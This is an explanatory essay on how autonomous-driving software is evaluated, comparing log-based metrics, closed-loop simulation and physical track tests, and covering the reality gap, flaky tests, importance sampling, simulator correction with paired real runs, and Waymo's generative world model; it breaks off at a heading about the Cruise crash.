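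In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored the same planners on logs and in simulation. They used nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of real driving data with a simulator, and ran 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The log score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The simulation scores depend on progress, comfort and safety margins, and usually fall to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. All scores run from 0 to 100.

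| Planner | Log score | Driving score, others replay the log | Driving score, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (fixed rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (fixed rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, then learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's own path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

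IDM is a rule more than twenty years old that keeps the car in the middle of its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead. It had the worst log score but drove better than every purely learned planner. In one scenario it took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its log score but did no harm on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated and it ran off the road.

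PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's log score can improve without any change in how the car drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so Dauner and colleagues kept those two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and let a learned network adjust only the rest. This doubled the log score from 42 to 84.

The last row gives reason to doubt the simulator's scores. A human actually drove that path, yet it scores 94 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and 80 when they react. Part of the shortfall from a perfect score occurs because the controller sometimes drifts off the path, but the two columns differ only in how the other vehicles behave. Dauner and colleagues call the replayed vehicles too aggressive, since they ignore the car being tested, and the reacting ones too passive. The simulation also gave every planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings,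 which no real perception system provides.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks are designed to keep the realism of logs while letting the software drive. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates new sensor images as the car moves, so the car has to deal with its own drift. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, is still an open-loop test but no longer relies on distance from the human's path. It projects a planned path four seconds ahead among the recorded road users and computes

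score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort, and EP for progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, an at-fault crash reduces the whole score to zero.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, tested whether scores on recorded logs predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA and simulated traffic that reacts. They used published results rather than running the planners themselves. For the old distance error, they report a rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score of −0.36 across seven planners, though a recalculation from their published pairs of scores gives −0.14. With so few planners, neither differs reliably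 from zero. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners and ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as the driving score.

This is a real improvement, but with only eight planners the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to nearly 1. The planners also differ in their cameras, networks and training data, and a single planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs.

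To certify driving software, a regulator needs to know how often it fails, which a correct ranking doesn't show. UniAD scored 97.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM for avoiding collisions but completed only 16% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. SparseDriveV2, which had the highest driving score of the eight, scored 98.5 and completed 70%. The two benchmarks measure different things, since the Bench2Drive routes are longer and contain deliberately difficult encounters. But a regulator who saw only the 0.7-point difference on NAVSIM could not have predicted the difference of 54 percentage points on Bench2Drive.

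Progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth on the routes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Bench2Drive penalises slowness heavily, so its driving score, too, measures more than safety.

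The best evidence in favour of logs comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a series of models of one design on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human drivers. The models that received more computing power predicted the recorded movements better, and they also failed less often in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The number of failures followed the curve

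failures = aCᵇ + K

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative, and *K* is a remainder that extra computing power would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found poor agreement because they compared planners of different designs, whereas their own models differed only in scale.

That argument is persuasive for a developer who wants to know whether the next version of the same system is better, but less so for certification. Baniodeh and colleagues count a scenario as failed if the car causes a collision or travels much further or much less far than the human did, so their closed-loop measure still partly measures imitation. They also adjusted each model to be about equally assertive before the comparison. The study comes from the company whose models it assesses, and its simulation mixed replayed and simulated road users.

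### Where the recordings come from

A log also reflects the place, season and kind of driving it was recorded in. Developers can reduce this sampling problem by recording more widely, but doing so doesn't fix the lack of reactions.

In nuScenes, the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so keeping the same speed and direction is usually right. This helps explain why Ego-MLP did so well without any input about its surroundings. Averages over such data hide how well software handles harder moments. Codevilla and colleagues examined three networks that predicted from real dashboard videos whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The networks were right 78% to 83% of the time overall, about 90% on straight driving, and 32% to 51% on turns.

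In the same study, Codevilla and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town in four kinds of weather, then tested them in that town and in a second town where it was sunset with light rain. A network trained on 25 hours of driving completed 76% of its trips in the first town and 4% in the second. The network that did best in the second town completed 56% of its trips there and 92% in the first. Town and weather changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and each percentage comes from only 25 trips.

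More training data from the first town did not help in the second. When the data grew from 5 to 25 hours, completed trips rose from 60% to 76% in the first town but fell from two out of 25 to one in the second. The 25-hour network's squared steering error was about 24 times as high on recordings from the second town as on those from the first. An open-loop test can therefore expose the effect of a change of place, but only if it includes recordings from the new place.

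More data also brings diminishing returns in some situations. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that prediction errors on turns fell steadily up to 8,192 hours of training data, then began to level off. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a planner trained by imitation collided and left the road less often as its training data grew, but the gains flattened after about 20,000 recorded scenes. These results make it risky to assume that more hours of the same driving will deal with the rare cases. They don't prove that the recordings lacked variety, because the limit may lie in the models as much as in the data.

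Choosing scenarios deliberately makes a test set more varied, but the set then doesn't show how often each situation occurs on the road. Waymo chose the scenarios for its closed-loop simulations to be interesting and diverse, so the share of them in which a model fails is not a failure rate per mile.

### What logs are still good for

Recorded logs are best suited to testing perception. If the software misses a pedestrian in a recorded image, that is an error regardless of what the car would have done next. Engineers can compare the software's detections with human labels on millions of real images. But the images show only what was visible from the route the human driver took.

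Logs are still useful for quickly checking each new version of a planner, especially with metrics that detect collisions and departures from the road. Some newer tests also allow for more than one good path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving includes a score based on human ratings. The survey treats log results as supporting evidence, not as final proof of driving quality.

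A developer who relies on logs alone may also fix the wrong faults. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, cite studies in which the inputs that caused failures in tests on recordings differed from those that caused failures when the software was in control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers support any claim about a planner with at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. The closed-loop test usually runs in a simulator, where the road, the sensor images and the car's movements may all differ from the real ones.

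## Running the same test in a simulator and in the physical world

A program that simulates a turn at a junction has to model everything that would act on the car in a real street. At each step, a fraction of a second long, it passes simulated sensor readings to the driving software and then moves the car and everyone around it. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide such a test into six parts, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

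| Part of the test | What it covers | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Road and conditions | Road shape, surface, weather, light | A slight slope is missing |
| Other road users | Their appearance and movement | A pedestrian never changes her mind |
| Sensing | Camera images, laser and radar readings | The images are cleaner than real ones |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The estimate is always exact |
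| Vehicle movement | Response to steering, brakes and throttle | The brakes act without delay |
| Computing | The driving software and the hardware that runs it | A faster computer shortens the reaction time |

Engineers can also mix real and simulated parts in one test. For example, a real car on an empty track can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data.

The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. If the simulated street is easier than the real one, a car may pass in simulation and fail on the road, which creates *false confidence*. A simulator can also cause a *false alarm*, a failure that does not occur in reality, and engineers then waste time searching the car for a fault that is in the simulator. False confidence is worse for certification because it can put a dangerous car on the road. The most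 direct way to detect either problem is to run the same test in the simulator and in the physical world.

### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same test in a simulator and in the physical world, using a Lincoln MKZ with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They scanned part of a test site in Concord, California, and built a *digital twin* of it, a virtual copy that included the bumps and cracks in the road. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, pauses briefly in the road and walks on. The test varies when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before pausing, and how long they pause. A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

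The team simulated 1,294 random combinations of these three values, and 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two safe by a wide margin. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a jointed dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. The final results cover 23 runs.

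| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Tests that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, and tests that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3% of theirs. The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe runs. Only one track run was unsafe after a pass in simulation, and it used a combination close to unsafe ones. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one of three track runs.

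The simulator was useful for finding failures. If the team had picked seven combinations at random, there would have been an 87% chance that none was among the 2% that were unsafe in simulation, and their day of track testing might have found no failures.

### What fifteen safe runs can show

A regulator would care most about the bottom row of the table, because it shows how often a test passed in simulation fails in reality. The observed rate is one in 15, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32%. Even that interval overstates the precision, since the 15 runs repeat only five combinations, which the team did not choose at random. The two combinations that were well clear of danger had no failures on the track, but they were run only five times in total. The zero-failure formula from the mileage calculation shows that this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

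Even a small error rate in this row could mean that the simulator missed more real failures than it found. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures, compared with only about 16 real ones among the failures it reported. The true number missed is probably much lower, because three of the five combinations were chosen for being close to unsafe ones, but 23 runs are too few to tell. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one simulated pass in 1,000 is unsafe, the team would need about 3,000 randomly chosen paired runs without a failure. At 25 runs a day, this would take eight people 120 days on the track.

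The overall agreement between simulator and track, 19 runs out of 23, is even less useful to a regulator. If one scenario in 1,000 is dangerous, a simulator that passes every scenario agrees with reality 99.9% of the time but misses every danger. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole two-by-two table and to separate routine scenarios from those near the pass mark.

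### Why the simulator and the track disagreed

Some of the disagreement between the simulator and track results came from the track tests, where a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown because the platform could not start it automatically. In five runs of one combination, the closest approach varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The results also depend on the pass mark, which was 2.5 metres from the car's centre. That distance leaves 40 centimetres at the front bumper but about 1.5 metres at the side. One of the five confirmed failures missed the mark by only 6 centimetres.

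To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using values measured during the real run. The simulated and real paths still differed. On a scale that combines metres and seconds, the difference was about 1 on average over a drive and between 5 and 11 at the worst moment. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. Sparser laser readings, artificial images and a different computer may also have contributed, but the experiment could not separate these causes. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

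### Small cars on a small track

Small cars make physical tests much cheaper. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used an electric car at one-sixteenth scale on an 11-metre track, and a digital twin of both, to test three neural networks that steer from camera images. Each network drove 50 laps without leaving the road, both physically and in simulation. The researchers then disturbed the camera images in the same ways in both settings, for example by adding blur or artificial fog. They also added patterns computed to mislead the network, known as *adversarial examples*. The table shows the results summed over the three networks.

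| Disturbance | Laps in each setting | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps with the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial examples | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Without the adversarial examples, the numbers of clean laps were similar, with 88 in simulation and 79 with the physical car. But the simulation results greatly overstated how well the car would handle changes in brightness, contrast and colour, and understated how well it would handle adversarial examples. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images disrupts the adversarial patterns. The physical car's failures were also more serious, as it left the track for good on 191 of the 285 laps without adversarial examples, compared with 152 in simulation.

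On undisturbed laps, the steering commands in the simulator and the physical world were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. One possible reason is that the simulator did not model the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels. Comparing only the commands would not have revealed the difference in paths.

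Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each setting, so some of the differences may come from the training rather than the simulator. Results from toy-sized cars on an empty track may also not carry over to full-sized cars in traffic.

### One warning system in two simulators

If two good simulators give different results for the same test, at least one is wrong. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one pedestrian and no buildings. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to find dangerous situations, and produced 400 in each simulator.

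A violation was a collision or near miss in which PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian. There were 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, but when Borg and colleagues ran the PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 of the violations recurred. When they ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, 212 recurred. The conditions in which PeVi failed also differed between the simulators, and the only consistent finding was that it does badly at 72 km/h or more.

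In 106 of the 151 violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes, so this difference must come from how the two simulators move cars and pedestrians, not from PeVi's ability to recognise people. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had no physical tests to compare with, so their study can't show which simulator was closer to reality.

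### When a repeated simulation gives a different result

Even in the same simulator, a test may pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. Software testers call such a test *flaky*. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites a finding by Amini and colleagues that flaky results are quite common when driver assistance systems are tested in simulation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator to be potentially flaky. The rate depends on the set-up and on what counts as a failure. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1% to 5% of the tests were flaky. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions drone tests whose results differed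 between simulation and reality, and also from one simulation to another.

Repeated simulations of the same test can differ, in part because a simulator runs many calculations at the same time and they don't always finish in the same order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and image rendering as causes. The driving software can be responsible too. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same track run five times, the car's path varied, although their simulator was built to give identical results for identical inputs. The variation must have come from Apollo, the driving software, or from its connection to the simulator.

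Running each test once is risky in these conditions. If a car fails a scenario 10% of the time, it will pass a single run 90% of the time, whereas 20 runs have an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure. Some researchers discard flaky tests, but this may remove informative ones. Fremont and colleagues suggest that widely varying results can indicate that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

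Repeating a test reduces random error, but it can't correct a simulator that is wrong in the same way every time. Some researchers therefore combine simulators and put the most trust in the failures they agree on. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two simulators together predicted the failures of lane-keeping software better than either did alone. But the study checked those predictions against a digital twin, which is also a simulation. Two simulators that both leave out steering delay would agree and still be wrong about a real car.

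### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the gap, and 56 only measure it. Sixteen of the 235 contain no substantive evaluation, and 15 of those sixteen propose a way to reduce the gap.

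The studies mostly measure the early stages of a drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four families:

- 107 studies compare sensor readings or what the software detects in them.
- 96 compare how the software drives, such as its speed or path.
- 37 compare the vehicle's physical response, such as acceleration.
- 34 compare safety outcomes, such as collisions.

Only 61 of the 235 studies use measurements from more than one family, and three use all four. Most of this research therefore makes it hard to tell whether a flaw in the simulated images, for example, would change the result of a safety test. Using several families doesn't prove that connection, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had traced it. Their figures cover only published research, and manufacturers may have made better comparisons that remain unpublished.

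### Realistic images and reliable verdicts

A flaw in a simulator's images affects the verdict only if it changes how the car drives enough to turn a pass into a failure. Many visible flaws make no difference. A planner that brakes in time for a crudely drawn pedestrian may brake at the same moment for a lifelike one. Much research tries to make the images more realistic, but this does not necessarily make a simulator more trustworthy.

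Flaws that people cannot see may matter more. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the real computer takes that much longer than the simulated one to apply the brakes, a car that stopped one metre short of a pedestrian in simulation will hit her on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that a neural network may respond differently to a real and a simulated image even when the two look alike to a person.

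Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe runs on the California track to look for causes. They attributed one to perception, because Apollo lost sight of the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Better images might help a simulator reproduce the collision, but the other five failures depend mainly on how the pedestrian moves and how the software reacts. These causes are hypotheses based on the replays, and Fremont and colleagues did not test them separately.

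### Valid for a stated use

Engineers who defend simulation argue that a simulator only has to be good enough for the decision it supports, not accurate in every respect. A simulator's *credibility* means the documented grounds for trusting its results for one stated use.

This defence is strong for some uses. A team that uses simulation to find faults can tolerate false alarms, because it can check each suspected failure on a track. When a team compares two versions of its software, an error that affects both equally may cancel out. Deciding whether a car passes a safety test is harder, because the simulator and the track must agree near the pass mark. Estimating how often the car will crash also requires knowing how often each situation occurs.

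Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, accepts some virtual tests if manufacturers check the model and confirm results physically. In these tests, the simulated car may be given perfect perception of its surroundings. That is reasonable for judging how a car brakes or steers, but it means the test can't show whether the car would detect a pedestrian.

The simulator's stated use also has to specify the driving conditions. Fremont and colleagues made their comparison on freshly paved streets with clear markings, at less than 30 miles per hour. Good agreement there would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate for a snowy road, so United Nations guidelines call for a justification whenever a simulator is used beyond the conditions in which it was checked. An update to the car or the simulator may also require new comparisons.

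### Correcting many simulations with a few real runs

A simulator with known errors can still help measure real performance if some of the simulated tests are also run in the physical world. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an established statistical method called *control variates*. Suppose a team wants to know the average distance a car keeps from pedestrians. The team tests 20 scenarios both on the road and in simulation, then simulates 10,000 more.

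In the 20 paired scenarios, the average distance is 4.0 metres on the road and 5.0 metres in simulation. In the 10,000 others, the simulated average is 4.6 metres. The 20 paired scenarios were therefore easier than usual, and the real average of 4.0 metres is probably too high. The correction is

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the extra simulations

where *F* is the real result, *G* is the simulated one, and *β* sets how strongly the simulations influence the estimate. With β at 0.8, the estimate is 4.0 − 4.0 + 3.68, or about 3.7 metres. The simulator may overstate every distance by a metre without doing any harm, because the same error appears in both averages of *G* and cancels out.

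The benefit depends on how closely the simulated results rise and fall with the real ones. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its random error) is at best

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)) × variance of F

If the simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, 192 paired runs and 100,000 extra simulations give as precise an estimate as 1,000 real runs alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes 752 pairs with the same number of extra simulations. If there is no correlation, the simulations don't help. Luo and colleagues tried the method on driving data and on a four-legged robot, and it made the estimates more precise in both cases. They also trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation but used up some of the pairs.

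The method assumes that the paired scenarios and the extra ones are random samples of the conditions the car will meet in service. If the team leaves out snow, the corrected estimate won't account for it. Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss another method, *conformal prediction*, which uses paired runs to calculate a range likely to contain the real result. Its usual guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the paired ones, and generally holds across many cases, not for each scenario.

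Rare failures are harder to estimate. Suppose that *F* is 1 when the car crashes and 0 when it doesn't. If none of the paired real runs contains a crash, *F* is always 0 in those pairs, and the best value of β calculated from them is also 0. The estimated crash rate is then zero, whatever happened in the 100,000 simulations. Luo and colleagues designed their method to estimate averages, and they treat measuring rare, extreme outcomes as a separate task.

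## Generating the rare events that data lack

Ordinary driving contains very few crashes, but a simulator can make a pedestrian step out from behind a van as often as the tester wants, without endangering anyone. Engineers who defend testing therefore argue that they can create the rare events their data lack. One method is *importance sampling*, which starts from a model of ordinary traffic and makes its dangerous moments more frequent. Another uses a *world model*, a neural network that generates new scenes, including some that no test car has recorded.

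### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian runs out from between parked cars on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 5% of these cases. That is one such crash per two million trips. A tester would need to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to see 50 crashes. If the simulator makes a pedestrian run out on one trip in ten, about 10,000 trips would be enough.

Fifty crashes in 10,000 trips is far too high as an estimate of the real crash rate, so each crash has to count for less. Importance sampling gives every simulated trip *x* a weight

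W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that trip in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimate from *n* simulated trips is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × crash(xᵢ)

where crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the test makes run-outs 10,000 times as common as they really are, so each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is 50 / 10,000 / 10,000, or one crash per two million trips, which is the correct rate.

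The method works only if q(x) is above zero for every trip that could happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. If the test never produces a certain kind of crash, weighting the results cannot account for it.

Choosing a good q is also hard, because a real trip depends on thousands of small decisions by many drivers. A bad q gives a few crashes enormous weights, and the estimate then varies widely from one set of simulations to the next.

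### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice. They started with a model of ordinary traffic built from recordings of human drivers. Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver can change lanes or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.

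In the test traffic, almost all drivers behave as they do in the recordings. The network controls only the probability that the most threatening vehicle at that moment makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The weight of a drive is the product of P/q over all its time steps.

The network learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. This method usually fails for rare crashes, because almost everything that happens in traffic is irrelevant to them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan test centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping.

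In a preliminary experiment, a network was trained only to make the car crash. The cuts to its training data removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

For the real tests, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing random error in the estimated crash rate, because a network that only tries to cause crashes would measure risk poorly. They also tried a version that learned from the traffic it was generating at the time. That traffic became increasingly dangerous during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. The number of crashes a generator produces is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

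The table shows how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
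| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the first test, the car crashed about once in 310 drives, some 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The number of drives needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, and roughly 290 crashes were needed to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted ones would have given.

Feng and colleagues checked this result by simulating 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The weighted rates agreed with the rates from these drives for each type of crash, within the precision of the estimates, as did the distribution of impact speeds.

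The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on empty tracks while a simulator supplied the other vehicles, so it could collide with them without damage. The figures for ordinary traffic on the tracks must be calculations, since nobody could have driven there 25 million times.

This is strong evidence that the method can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Feng and colleagues call their estimates *unbiased*, meaning that on average they equal the results from their model of ordinary traffic. Such an estimate can still be wrong about a real street if the model leaves something out. Test engineers describe a street in six layers, and the experiments mainly varied two of them, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest that engineers could add weather and other factors by collecting more data.

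### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

A tester who relies on importance sampling has to know how often each dangerous event occurs on real roads. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write the overall risk as a sum over types of scenario:

risk = Σ (frequency of the type) × (chance of failure in that type)

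Simulation can measure the second factor very precisely, but any error in the first carries over in full to the result. The following table describes an imaginary car whose testers estimated the frequency of one event correctly, put another at a tenth of its true value, and never thought of a third. Frequencies and crashes are per million trips.

| Event | Real frequency | Assumed frequency | Chance of a crash | Real crashes | Estimated crashes |
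|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| A pedestrian runs out | 100 | 10 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| A load falls off a truck | 20 | 0 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 1.5 |

Because the assumed frequency of the pedestrian event is ten times too low, its contribution to the estimated risk is also ten times too low. The falling load adds nothing to the estimate. The car's actual crash rate is more than five times what the testers think. Running a thousand times as many simulations would only make their estimate converge more closely on 1.5.

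The errors also mislead the developer about what to fix. The estimate attributes two-thirds of the crashes to sharp cut-ins, which actually cause one in eight.

Measuring the frequencies takes real driving. As with RAND's death rate, an estimate to within 20% requires about 96 cases. Observing that many pedestrians running out would take 9.6 million trips. Measuring the crashes directly to the same precision would take 192 million trips, so the method reduces the driving by a factor of 20, much less than the 10,000-fold reduction in simulation.

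### Choosing scenarios without frequencies

Many developers choose scenarios that look difficult, run them and fix whatever goes wrong, without estimating frequencies. This is the usual form of *scenario-based testing*. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers can't yet use this approach to determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Even tests that cover every item on a list don't give the probability of a crash on the next trip.

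They also question whether difficult scenarios are always the best way to find faults. Suppose that the software has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of ordinary situations, and that the developer repairs it perfectly once a test reveals it. After *t* randomly chosen tests, the expected failure rate is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

If the developer chooses the scenarios deliberately, and each one reveals the fault with probability *d*, the expected rate is

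q(1 − d)ᵗ

The chosen scenarios are better only if *d* is greater than *q*. Whether it is depends on where the fault is, even when someone has selected the scenarios for being dangerous.

For example, suppose a developer divides driving into 100 types of scenario and tests each equally often, and a fault affects 1% of the situations in one type. If that type makes up one in 10,000 real situations, equal testing finds the fault 100 times as fast as testing situations drawn at random from real driving. If it makes up a fifth of real situations, random testing is 20 times as fast, because 99% of the equal tests go to other types. A fault in the common type also causes far more failures on the road, so finding it matters more.

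Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. Their model is deliberately simple, and real software has many faults that repairs may not fully remove. But the model gives developers a good reason to keep testing ordinary situations as well as dramatic ones.

### The Waymo World Model

Importance sampling can only sample events that its traffic model contains. A world model learns from video how scenes look and change, and can generate the next moments of a scene in response to what the car does. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February for testing its robotaxis.

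The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate what its cars' sensors would record, including camera images and *lidar* readings, which are distances measured with lasers.

Engineers can write a prompt that sets the weather or the time of day, or describes an entirely new scene. Waymo has shown examples with a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Engineers can also move other road users, change the road layout and set the traffic lights.

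The model can also start from the log of a real drive and continue the scene along a different route, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone first when it gave way. Older methods reconstruct a scene from the recorded images, and the reconstruction breaks down when the car moves too far from its original path. Waymo says its model keeps the scene realistic and consistent in such cases, which would remove one limitation of recorded logs.

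The model can also convert ordinary video from a phone or dashboard camera into the corresponding camera and lidar data. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they come from real footage. Long scenes are harder to keep stable, so Waymo has developed a more efficient version of the model for them.

A model that has learned from video improves on a fixed list of parameters because nobody has to program the shape of an elephant or the look of a flooded street. It may also add details that the engineer did not ask for.

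Waymo claims that the model provides a more rigorous safety benchmark and prepares its cars for rare situations before the cars encounter them on the road. As evidence, it published example scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

A person can tell whether a generated elephant looks right in a camera image, but not whether the lidar readings are right. The model's output is hardest to check in the situations where it would be most useful, because Waymo's fleet has never observed some of them and so has no recordings for comparison.

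Simulations of everyday scenes are easier to check. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation, and accepting a simulator only if the two rates agree within a chosen margin at a chosen level of confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (about 2.3%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes.

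The tester then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow interval applies to the simulator, while the 500 road scenarios still leave an interval of roughly 1.8% to 5.0% for the real car. If failures are very rare, the road sample will probably contain none, and a simulator that also misses them can pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore want other evidence too, such as reasons to trust the simulator's physics.

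Generated scenes also don't indicate how often the events they depict happen. Engineers could use weather records to estimate how often a car will encounter a tornado, but they would have to guess how often it will encounter a flooded street with floating furniture.

### The Cruise crash

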